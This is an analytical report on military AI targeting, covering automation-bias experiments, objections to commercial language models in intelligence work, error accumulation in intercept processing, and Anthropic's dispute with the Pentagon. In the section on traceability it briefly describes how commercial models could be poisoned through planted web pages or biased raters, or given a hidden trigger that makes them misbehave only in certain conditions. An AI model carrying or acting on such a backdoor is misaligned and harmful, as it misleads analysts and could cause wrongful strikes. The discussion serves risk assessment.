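The records would be simple. For each strike, they would need to show whether a person or a model first proposed the target, the model's version if one was used, the date of the newest image anyone consulted, who reviewed the file and for how long, and what investigators later found at the site. The Maven Smart System already carries a target from detection to damage assessment, so much of this information must pass through it.

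## Experiments on whether soldiers trust AI too much

Without records of how officers handle Maven's proposals, the best evidence on whether people catch a machine's mistakes comes from experiments. Researchers decide which recommendations are wrong, so they can count how many participants follow the wrong ones.

### Following wrong advice

By far the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), involved 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with some features obscured and seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds a "team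 member" then offered a verdict, and participants could keep or change their answer.

The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right or wrong.

Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. When the adviser was an algorithm, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that automation bias is worst among people who know a little about AI. They liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

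However, the percentages measure how often participants changed their answers, and some of those changes corrected errors, since about half of the advice was right. Participants had also identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing does not become less accurate by taking advice. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so few were at the knowledgeable end of the scale.

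The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues did count errors. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's officer academy and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only when the advice came from the algorithm, and only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide to see whether the advice was wrong.

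| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with advice from the algorithm | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed the answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the advice was correct and so could not mislead anyone. If half of the advice was wrong, the cadets made their 20 errors in about 258 rounds, or 8%, and the public made its 143 errors in about 796, or 18%. The estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model that uses only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, attitudes to AI and skill at the task. They better measure how often a person would be misled by a wrong recommendation. Because the cadets made so few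 errors, their true rate could plausibly be from 4.4% to 12.1%.

Even the 8.3% figure understates how often cadets would miss a wrong recommendation, because it includes only those who gave up a right answer. It leaves out cadets who had already made the same mistake as the algorithm and would have kept their wrong answer. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did as well in the easier rounds, about 23% of the wrong recommendations went to cadets who already agreed with them, and about 31% ended in a wrong answer. Most of those errors would have happened without the algorithm, but a supervisor who makes the same mistake as the machine cannot catch it.

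Kahn and colleagues suspect that the cadets did better than the public because West Point trains them in decision-making and AI use, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did, when chatbots were already familiar, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. The cadets were also much better at the task to begin with. The matched public identified only 52% of the practice aircraft. The model adjusts for sex and practice scores, but it cannot separate the effect of training from the effects of other differences between people who attend a military academy and those who don't.

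Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, and an army would want soldiers to respond this way if the label were accurate. But the "tested" advisers in the experiment were wrong just as often as the others, so the label gave cadets no information about accuracy. Training of this kind therefore protects soldiers only if their superiors describe the software honestly.

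The study also could not test whether people miss a problem when the machine raises no alert, which is another form of automation bias. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The cadets' low error rate therefore provides no evidence about the kind of failure reported at Minab.

### Rejecting correct advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice at about the same rate, 44% and 45%. They infer that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

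These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Four of the experiment's nine conditions involved advice from the algorithm, so 236 cadets judging five easier aircraft each would have received advice about 524 times. The 516 rounds must therefore include nearly all of these cases, even those in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as rejecting the advice. If cadets were right as often as in practice, this would explain about 200 of their 229 supposed rejections.

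On the same assumptions, cadets who were wrong and received correct advice ignored it about half the time, while the public ignored it about four-fifths of the time. These fractions are rough because the real rounds had time limits and the practice rounds did not. They suggest that cadets may have been better than the public at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice.

An Israeli study asked people to approve strikes, a task closer to a targeting officer's work. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI system that a military uses for targeting. Their project description calls the study a survey experiment in which participants assess intelligence from either AI or human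 analysts.

The personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This gap disappeared in the second experiment, which gave participants more detail about the evidence. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

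This is the strongest evidence against the idea that soldiers defer to machines, because the participants were military personnel and the decisions were about strikes. But it only measures how much they trust software compared with colleagues. Suppose officers approve 80% of the strikes that analysts propose and 70% of those that software proposes, and one in ten proposals from each source is wrong. If the officers cannot tell good proposals from bad ones, a tenth of the strikes they approve are still wrong. Their caution about the software prevents some wrongful strikes, along with the same proportion of justified ones.

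More information should therefore help if it lets officers recognise bad proposals. According to the article's abstract, the extra information encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But closing the gap in approvals is not necessarily an improvement, because a few plausible details may also make officers more willing to approve a wrong target.

Approval also depended on factors unrelated to the source of the intelligence. Men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, according to a reader's summary of the article in the comments on *AI for Military Support*, a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026). Keeping a human in the loop also brings those attitudes into the decision.

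Australian trainee officers seem to have ignored AI-style labels altogether when deciding whether to shoot. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recruited 81 trainees in 2024 to operate a simulated remote gun. Each trainee watched 12 video clips in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and could click a mouse to fire. The rules allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of image recognition software, and the labels could be right or wrong.

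The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. In one set of clips, the trainees were much more likely to make the wrong decision when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. Accurate labels did not significantly improve their decisions, even though mistaking a camera for a weapon is an error that defenders of the technology hope it will prevent. The sample was small, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The researchers had also warned participants that the labels could be inaccurate, which may have led some to disregard them. If so, a warning can prevent automation bias, but it also makes the software less useful.

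In a study for the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) found a similar pattern among professionals choosing user-interface settings with an AI agent. Experienced people were more accurate when the agent's recommendations were easier to explain, but self-described experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Self-described non-experts accepted recommendations more readily when the agent presented them differently each time. The task was far removed from targeting, but the study adds to the evidence that experience makes people more resistant to machine advice.

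### Whether the supervisor can see the evidence

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to tell enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty, with advice from a humanlike robot. They concluded that people trusted the robot too much, in contrast to the experiments that point towards aversion. In their first experiment, it made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen.

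One likely reason the results conflict is that the experiments differed in how much people could see without the machine. The Australian trainees watched the stranger directly and relied on their own eyes. West Point's low error rate comes from rounds in which every cadet had enough visual information to check the answer. Holbrook and colleagues designed their images to be uncertain. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about three percentage points. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because differences between soldiers and other participants may also have contributed.

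AI targeting systems differ in how much they let a reviewer check. An analyst looking at a clear picture of a vehicle that Maven has labelled is in roughly the same position as the West Point cadets. An officer who sees a high Lavender score and listens for a male voice has almost no way to tell whether the machine is wrong. The favourable results should therefore apply better to image recognition than to scores built from phone records and contacts. Even with images, a reviewer may correctly identify a building but have no way to know who uses it.

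### Conditions that the experiments leave out

The time limits in these experiments, seven or ten seconds, were shorter than the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer described, although the cadets only had to compare a picture with a guide. They made just ten decisions, and the median participant finished the whole survey in 12 minutes. The results don't show how a reviewer performs after hundreds of decisions in a day, or at the end of a month of night shifts. Fatigue might make people accept whatever is on the screen, or reject anything that requires more work.

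Participants in the experiments also did not have to answer to a superior who wanted more targets, as staff of Israel's target-production division felt they did. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that a military leaves less opportunity for real deliberation when it associates success with the speed and scale of targeting. A reviewer in that position may check targets only as a formality.

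Participants also knew that researchers were studying them. Another reader of Schneier asked whether this had made the Israeli personnel more careful, and noted that the article itself mentions reports of 20-second approvals. Those reports are compatible with the experiment's findings, since the accounts from Gaza suggest that officers may skip checks because they are ordered to, rather than because they trust the software.

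Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that standard procedures may tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, they write, the cause lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, not with the operator's psychology. They suggest studying such effects in laboratory experiments with whole teams. They also want experiments with sergeants, mid-career officers and the other services, since a 22-year-old cadet may behave differently from a colonel.

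Another gap is the quality of the advice. The aircraft advisers were wrong half the time, and a military would probably not buy a system that unreliable. Earlier research suggests that people rely too much on software that is consistently accurate. The participants received no feedback after the practice rounds, so they could not learn from experience whether to trust the adviser. An officer who has seen a system give correct advice for weeks might become less watchful than any cadet in the survey.

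Together, the experiments weaken the claim that soldiers naturally defer to machines. They do much less to weaken the claim that supervisors will miss errors, because supervisors can fail for other reasons, as the Vincennes crew did. In a targeting unit, the reason may be a quota or a long list of targets. Commanders could measure the effect of those pressures by adding known false targets to a unit's review queue, with no possibility of a strike, and counting how many the reviewers reject at different workloads.

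### Options a commander never sees

Some critics think that focusing on the moment of approval misses the software's earlier influence. In the experiments, researchers gave participants a single aircraft, person or strike to judge. But in a military headquarters, software may already have selected which of thousands of sites deserve attention. Sharma, writing for an Indian defence institute, describes Lavender as a system that determines how information is "processed, filtered, and presented" to its users. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) likewise challenges the view that these systems augment human decisions without influencing them.

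A headquarters might have 400 possible targets and software that ranks them and displays the top ten. The commander studies all ten carefully, rejects two as doubtful and orders attacks on the other eight. He has shown no automation bias, and a rejection rate of 20% looks like serious oversight. But the software's ranking may have favoured targets that aircraft could reach quickly, so he never saw a more important one that would have taken longer to strike. The screen may also have omitted a recent report that one of the eight buildings had become a clinic, so he would not have known to reject that target.

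Maven can filter information in more than one stage. According to Georgia Tech (2026), Claude helps planners sort what other algorithms have already picked out. If those algorithms miss something, a planner who examines only the sorted results has no sign that it is missing.

Access to the underlying data may not solve this. Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في حرب الإبادة* (2026) describes a paper in which Yagil Levy and a colleague at the Open University of Israel argue that even decision-makers who can see the raw intelligence cannot reconstruct why the system chose a target, because the choice may rest on correlations among millions of variables. An officer can still check a single target against independent evidence, but he can't use that evidence to find out why the system left something out.

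Defenders can answer that commanders have always depended on other people to filter information. Staff officers choose which reports to pass on and usually present only a few courses of action. Modern sensors collect far more than a headquarters could read, so without software, either tired people would do the filtering or most of the material would go unread. Opinio Juris' earlier analysis of Lavender and the Gospel accepts that their output might be a useful starting point if enough analysts examined each recommendation.

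But a commander can ask a staff officer what he left out and why, and officers with different backgrounds are likely to leave out different things. Software used across a whole command may make the same omission everywhere. The commander's options also depend on how the military configures the system. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) describes arrangements that leave more or less room for human choice. A display that always included the option of waiting and the strongest evidence against attacking a target would leave more room than a ranked list of targets.

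Shereshevsky doubts the claims about automation bias but worries that the same software could lead armies to attack more targets. In work with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, he argues that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies have often held back, partly because they could not find or strike everything, and software that supplies many more targets would weaken that practical limit. This argument does not depend on officers trusting the software too much, and neither does Ben Daniel's harsher version about Gaza, which is that AI gave mass bombing the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions.

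Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether an AI system mistook a school for a military target in the Minab strike is too narrow, because the software is part of a larger targeting infrastructure. More useful questions for an investigation include what the screen showed, what the available databases contained and which of that information never reached the person who approved the strike.

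The argument that AI targeting systems narrow the options commanders consider has much less experimental support than automation bias does. Dorsey and Bo rely on a case study of Israel's reported use of such systems, which cannot show what the same commanders would have considered without them. Researchers could test the argument by giving two groups of experienced officers the same raw intelligence, letting only one group use a system that ranks targets, and recording which options each group discussed before deciding. They could also hide evidence against some of the targets in the raw intelligence and count how often each group found it.

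## Objections to commercial AI models in intelligence and targeting

Researchers could count mistakes in the aircraft experiments because every picture had one correct answer, but staff who ask a large language model to summarise fifty intercepted phone calls have no single correct summary to check it against. Two good analysts would write different summaries, and either might leave out something that later proves important.

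The developer of a tank classifier decides its inputs and outputs in advance. Testers can then collect images from the region where the army expects to fight and count how many tanks the software misses and how many tractors it labels as tanks. Foundation models are not limited to a set of inputs and outputs in this way. The same chatbot can translate a call, draft an order and suggest a target, and its answer may change with the wording of the request. A test of how well it translates is poor evidence of how well it suggests targets. Some objections to commercial models therefore apply less, or not at all, to Maven's vehicle detectors.

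### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the debate about dangerous AI has focused too much on whether chatbots could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They want more attention on how armed forces already use AI to gather intelligence, watch people and find targets. Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, and Meredith Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal.

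They write that Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? are not foundation models but set a precedent for using error-prone predictions from personal data to guide attacks. They fear that commercial models will extend this practice. The errors reported in Gaza are therefore evidence about how an army checks software, but not about how often a commercial model would misidentify someone.

Much of the case against commercial models concerns personal data. Developers train these models on scraped web pages and data from brokers, which include details of ordinary people's lives. Armies can use these details to decide whom to watch, just as companies use them to sell advertising. Attackers have recovered training data by studying a model's answers, and some attempts to make models forget particular records have made those records easier to reconstruct. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that no method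 reliably prevents the personal data in a foundation model from being used for surveillance or targeting.

This is a serious privacy objection, but it does not depend on unreliability, because a model that recalled everyone's details perfectly would be more useful for surveillance. It is also unclear how much a hostile state would gain by extracting personal data from a model. Khlaaf and colleagues describe no case of an army finding targets this way, and a state can often buy such data from brokers.

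The traceability objection is closer to the unreliability argument. Engineers who build safety-critical equipment document every component and its origin so that they can trace faults and rule out tampering. Nobody outside the company can do this for a commercial model. Its developer may have trained it on billions of web pages and then adjusted it using ratings from a large, anonymous workforce. Someone could plant misleading pages for the developer's software to collect, or a worker could deliberately reward bad answers. An attacker might also hide a trigger that makes the model misbehave only in certain circumstances.

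Such sabotage is harder to find than ordinary mistakes. A tester who samples a thousand translations will learn how often the model errs by accident, but the saboteur's trigger may appear in none of them. Classifiers can be sabotaged too, but a saboteur has fewer ways to tamper with a narrow model trained on images that the army collected itself. Disconnecting a commercial model from the internet stops outsiders from typing requests into it, but does not change what it has already learned. An enemy can also mislead a model through the material it reads. Khlaaf and colleagues mention a defence contractor, Primer, that advertised software that writes targeting reports from public sources, where armies and propagandists routinely plant false information.

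They conclude that it may be necessary to separate military AI and personal data from commercial models altogether, but concede that a model built only for the military would still make mistakes and could leak its training data. Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, had also warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". The Navy has since adopted them for office work, giving its commands until the end of April 2026 to move their sensitive but unclassified generative AI work to a Pentagon service built on commercial models.

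### Whether military AI has lower safety standards

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) covers testing more fully than *Mind the Gap*. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its safety specifications, from validation, which checks that it does its intended job in its operating environment without unacceptable risk. Validation therefore requires a stated job. Khlaaf and West compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use rather than vehicles in general. On this view, a high score on puzzles and general tasks cannot show that a model is fit to find targets.

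They also claim that armies are fielding AI that performs far below the standards of other safety-critical fields. One such standard is safety integrity levels, a scale for protective functions such as an emergency shutdown. A function at the lowest level may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01%.

Lavender's reported 10% error rate would barely reach the lowest level, and Maven's 60% accuracy in the tests made public in 2024 would fall well short of it. But the comparison is loose, because the levels measure how often a safeguard fails when something has already gone wrong, while the AI figures measure how many identifications are right.

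Khlaaf and West's evidence is mostly that nobody has set a military risk threshold, and they do not identify one that was lowered. AI companies have published safety frameworks without clear numerical limits. A unit for rapid experimentation replaced the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which studied generative AI, and has disclosed little about its testing. Khlaaf and West think that elected bodies and the public should decide how much risk is tolerable, and that engineers should only measure it. Their model is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. A limit for targeting would be harder to define, since attacks are meant to kill some people. It might cap the share of wrongly identified targets, but Khlaaf and West do not propose a figure.

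Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways and because safety concerns the harm a failure causes, not how well a system usually does its job. They are right that the kind of failure matters. If twenty translators each misunderstand a different slang word, their colleagues may notice, but one model can repeat the same misunderstanding in every file. Still, a comparison with people is hard to avoid in intelligence work. Khlaaf and West note that early risk analysts did not compare nuclear systems with people because human labour could not replace those systems. But people can translate intercepts and write target files, and an army that gives up the software will need them to, so their error rate is part of the decision.

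### Staff work on GenAI.mil

Much of the American military's use of commercial models is office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a secure site that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the department had 80,000 AI users that month and that 1.5 million people were using the site by June. The site added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August. By late September, it had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026). The Pentagon has a workforce of about 3 million.

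Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) explains that the site handles only unclassified work and that officials do not intend to use its models for combat. As an example of the site's value, the Pentagon told Congress that nine writers from the 18th Airborne Corps, an early user of the Maven Smart System, used it to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. A much larger staff would traditionally have needed six to nine months. Like the published claims for Maven, this example covers speed and staffing but not the quality of the work.

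The unreliability argument is weak against most of this work. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes another use, writing reports for Congress. A false statement in such a report could mislead lawmakers, but someone can correct it later, so the harm is usually reversible.

Commercial models can still be used in combat even if the site is not. The Pentagon is developing other AI for classified networks, and Maven reportedly used Claude to rank targets in the Iran war. Staff can also copy text from one system to another. The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo reached officers as ordinary intelligence, whichever chatbot the analyst used.

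Generated text can also make a report harder to judge. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One that language models remove clues about the writer that readers use to evaluate a text. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* also describes research from the Wharton business school that found people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The cadets at West Point were much more careful, but they could check an aircraft against a guide, and few staff officers have a guide for checking a paragraph.

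### Translation errors in Israeli targeting

The best public evidence about commercial models in targeting comes from a 2025 Associated Press investigation. Its reporters interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and reviewed internal company data. An intelligence officer said the army used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. Staff could then search the text, for example for people giving each other directions, and compare the results with the army's own targeting systems to find locations.

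The company data showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI's models, but did not specify which of those models. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its speech recognition model, sometimes invents text that nobody spoke, including violent language. A threat invented in the transcript of an intercepted call could be deadly, but the investigation does not establish that the army used Whisper.

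It does give more detail about the translation error that Khlaaf cited. The Arabic word for the grip on a grenade launcher's tube also means "payment", and the software chose the wrong meaning. The person verifying the translation missed the mistake at first, but an officer who happened to be there caught it. He said the error could have put people on target lists for discussing payments, whereas Khlaaf said that people had ended up on a list.

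The Israeli military says an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target. In this case a reviewer with the right skill missed the error, and a second person outside the procedure caught it. This is only a single example, but it is direct evidence for the premise that supervisors miss errors.

The same officer described a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which contained at least 1,000 students' names from an exam list. The system had attached it to several people's profiles as the only incriminating evidence, and he said the students could have been wrongly flagged if he had not noticed. The Associated Press does not attribute this error to a commercial model. Any reviewer who opened the file could have recognised a list of exam candidates, so a short check of the evidence would have been enough to catch the error.

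The number of similar errors that led to attacks is unknown. Sources told the reporters that AI's part in a mistake is extremely hard to isolate because armies combine AI with so much other intelligence. The Israeli military declined to answer detailed questions about commercial products, but said that AI tools made its intelligence "more accurate and more effective" and had often helped to minimise civilian casualties.

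### The model trained on intercepted conversations

Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, found commercial models inadequate for its purposes. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) reports that the unit set out to build a large language model from intercepted conversations between Palestinians. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, said in a lecture that existing models could process only standard Arabic, the form used in news and formal writing, and not spoken dialects. OpenAI had also refused the unit's request to run its model inside the unit's closed network, though the army later bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft.

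Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed. One said the unit had trained it on 100 billion words of Arabic, some from surveillance. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had used it. Officers hoped it would answer questions about particular people.

Unit 8200 sensibly tried to fix a reliability problem by training the model on the kind of speech it would have to understand, but this required the private calls of people whom nobody suspected of a crime. One source said that an ordinary call asking someone to come outside a school had no intelligence value but was "gold" for training. The two main concerns about these models, reliability and privacy, therefore conflict, because personal data makes a model of spoken dialect more accurate.

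Better training data would not stop a model from inventing answers. Ori Goshen is co-chief executive of AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, some of whose employees worked on the project as reservists. He said that such models answer any question, but that the answers often make no sense.

Unit 8200 already uses smaller language models to transcribe and translate calls. Sources said these models let commanders in the West Bank read intercepts in Hebrew and choose people to arrest without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's language centres. That removes a specialist who might have noticed a mistranslation. In the West Bank, though, the sources were more worried about the number of arrests than about accuracy, because a vague suspicion is often enough for the army to hold someone for six months without trial. The army told the reporters that it uses technology through "a rigorous process led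 by professionals".

### How errors add up between a phone call and a nomination

Suppose software transcribes an intercepted call, translates it, summarises it and nominates the caller as a possible militant. Each step is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, so a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all four steps are right is:

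0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Out of 1,000 calls, about 185 would contain at least one mistake. If each step were right 99% of the time, only about 39 would.

In practice, the steps' errors are probably not independent, which usually makes the chain more accurate. A bad phone line or an unfamiliar dialect makes every step harder, so mistakes tend to fall on the same calls. If all four steps failed on exactly the same 5% of calls, the chain would be right 95% of the time. If no two steps ever failed on the same call, it would be right 80% of the time, which is the lowest possible accuracy as long as each step really is right on 95% of calls.

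The more serious danger is that the 95% was measured on easier material. A developer might have tested the translator on clean transcripts of standard Arabic, but in the field it receives dialect and the transcriber's mistakes. If each step were right only 85% of the time there, the whole chain would be right about 52% of the time. Khlaaf and West warn that errors can accumulate in this way through every phase of an attack, including the assessment afterwards.

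Chains are more accurate when someone can correct an earlier step. If a reviewer caught half of the mistakes in the first example and added none, the share of correct results would rise from 81% to about 91%. But catching a mistranslation usually requires going back to the original recording, which the Associated Press's sources described as an extra step. A reviewer who reads only the summary may miss the error, because the summary can be coherent even when the translation is wrong.

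A second model is a weaker check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* tells staff that the choice of chatbots on GenAI.mil lets them get "a first, second and third opinion". If all three models learned from similar web pages, they may misunderstand the same rare word, and their agreement would make a reviewer more confident in the wrong answer. Overlapping errors can make a chain of steps fail less often, but they make comparing opinions less useful.

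An error in 19% of calls does not mean that 19% of nominations are wrong. Many errors are harmless, such as a mistranslated greeting, and some take a name off the list by making a militant sound innocent. But if few callers are militants, wrong nominations could still outnumber correct ones. An army would have to measure the share of wrong nominations by sampling the people nominated and listening to their original calls.

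### What defenders can claim

Defenders of these models have a good case when staff can trace an answer to its source. Goshen's example is asking whether two people had ever met, using records scattered across several databases. If the model answers yes and links to the relevant message, the analyst can read it. This is much safer than asking whether someone is a militant, because the evidence is in one place and the analyst makes the final inference. A negative answer is harder to check, since the analyst would have to search everything the model might have missed.

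Another reason to use the models is that analysts are overloaded. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who now researches military issues at Oxford, told +972 Magazine that a tool like ChatGPT could detect threats people might miss, but she warned of false connections and serious mistakes. An intercept that nobody has time to translate may contain evidence of an attack or evidence that a suspect is a civilian. Without the model, an army may translate fewer calls more accurately, but it could strike the wrong person either way.

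The benefit is clearest when software only selects what people should look at. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes this arrangement in Israel's in-house systems, which flag areas that merit attention and leave people to create the targets. This is still faster than sorting the intelligence by hand. If the analysts then study each area properly, a false lead wastes their time without killing anyone.

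Although a chatbot has no single task, armies could also answer much of the objection about validation by testing each task they give it, keeping to the tasks they have tested, and repeating the tests whenever the supplier changes the model. An army could test translation of phone calls in Gaza's dialect by having Arabic speakers check a random sample against the recordings, then test summaries separately by listing the facts that each should contain. Khlaaf and West accept evaluation for a specific use, but they object that armies and companies substitute general benchmarks for it.

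Keeping to those limits may be the hardest part, because a chatbot will accept almost any request. Anthropic reportedly had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. A former senior military official told Defense One that finding out where these models work was becoming "a journey of discovery for the government", and guessed that AI companies had only one or two people on site, if any, to help users. An army that wants the flexibility of a general model must therefore do much of the testing itself.

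### A standard other than reliability

Some military tasks have no correct answer to test software against, even afterwards. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that reliability is a reasonable standard for software that classifies objects, describes current conditions or summarises information, but works badly for software that writes plans or predicts what an enemy will do. The outcome of a plan doesn't show how good it was, because the best available plan can fail and a badly reasoned one can succeed by luck.

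C. Anthony Pfaff, who directs research at the college, borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, has a right answer that more data can help to find. A mystery, such as what an enemy commander intends, has no objectively correct solution. For mysteries, Pfaff wants commanders to judge the "fit" of the whole arrangement of people, models and procedures. He compares such an arrangement to a predator, which does not need to catch everything it chases. Commanders would ask whether it presents the relevant facts intelligibly, produces plausible explanations, and revises them when events prove them wrong. They would repeat this assessment in every decision cycle.

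Pfaff is right that one accuracy score cannot settle whether a planning tool deserves trust, but critics still have reason for concern. Identifying a man as a militant is a puzzle by Pfaff's own definition, because there is a fact about whether he belongs to the group. The transcription, translation and summary that lead to his name are puzzles too. A target list should still be assessed for its error rate, even when it is part of a wider planning process.

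Fit also depends on accurate feedback. A staff can usually see within days whether the enemy made the move it predicted, but it may never find out that it killed the wrong man. Pfaff offers no score below which a commander should stop using a system. The comparison with a predator is also limited, because a predator that misses its prey loses only a meal. Staff can practise the cycle in exercises, but in a real war the first feedback arrives after the first strikes.

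## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over reliability

In early 2026 Anthropic made the unreliability argument about its own product, refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons because it did not consider current models reliable enough. The Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. The court filings quote private emails and sworn declarations, so the reasoning on both sides is better documented than anything about Lavender or Maven.

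### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the terms, which by January 2026 allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things. They had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. For two years the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

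In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's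 name for the Pentagon. He pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

### Why Anthropic refused

Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" one day, but that the most advanced models at the time were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist, and offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable. The Pentagon did not accept the offer.

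This is the simplest form of the unreliability argument. Because a fully autonomous weapon has no supervisor, Anthropic needed to show only that the model makes grave errors and that no safeguard would stop them, not that officers defer to machines or work too fast.

Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was mainly about values. He called it "incompatible with democratic values" and argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a profile of anyone. A more accurate model would make this worse, so improving reliability would not answer the objection.

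The division is less clear in the other documents. Anthropic's complaint, excerpted on the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026), says that Claude "cannot safely or reliably be used" for either surveillance or autonomous weapons. In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei warned that a surveillance system might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a worry about errors. In a January essay, he called for "bright red lines" on both uses to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A government could abuse a perfectly accurate autonomous weapon, so Anthropic might not drop its objection once the technology became reliable.

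Amodei also did not say how reliable a model would have to be. He gave no error rate or test, so neither the Pentagon nor anyone else could tell when a model was reliable enough.

### The designation and the lawsuits

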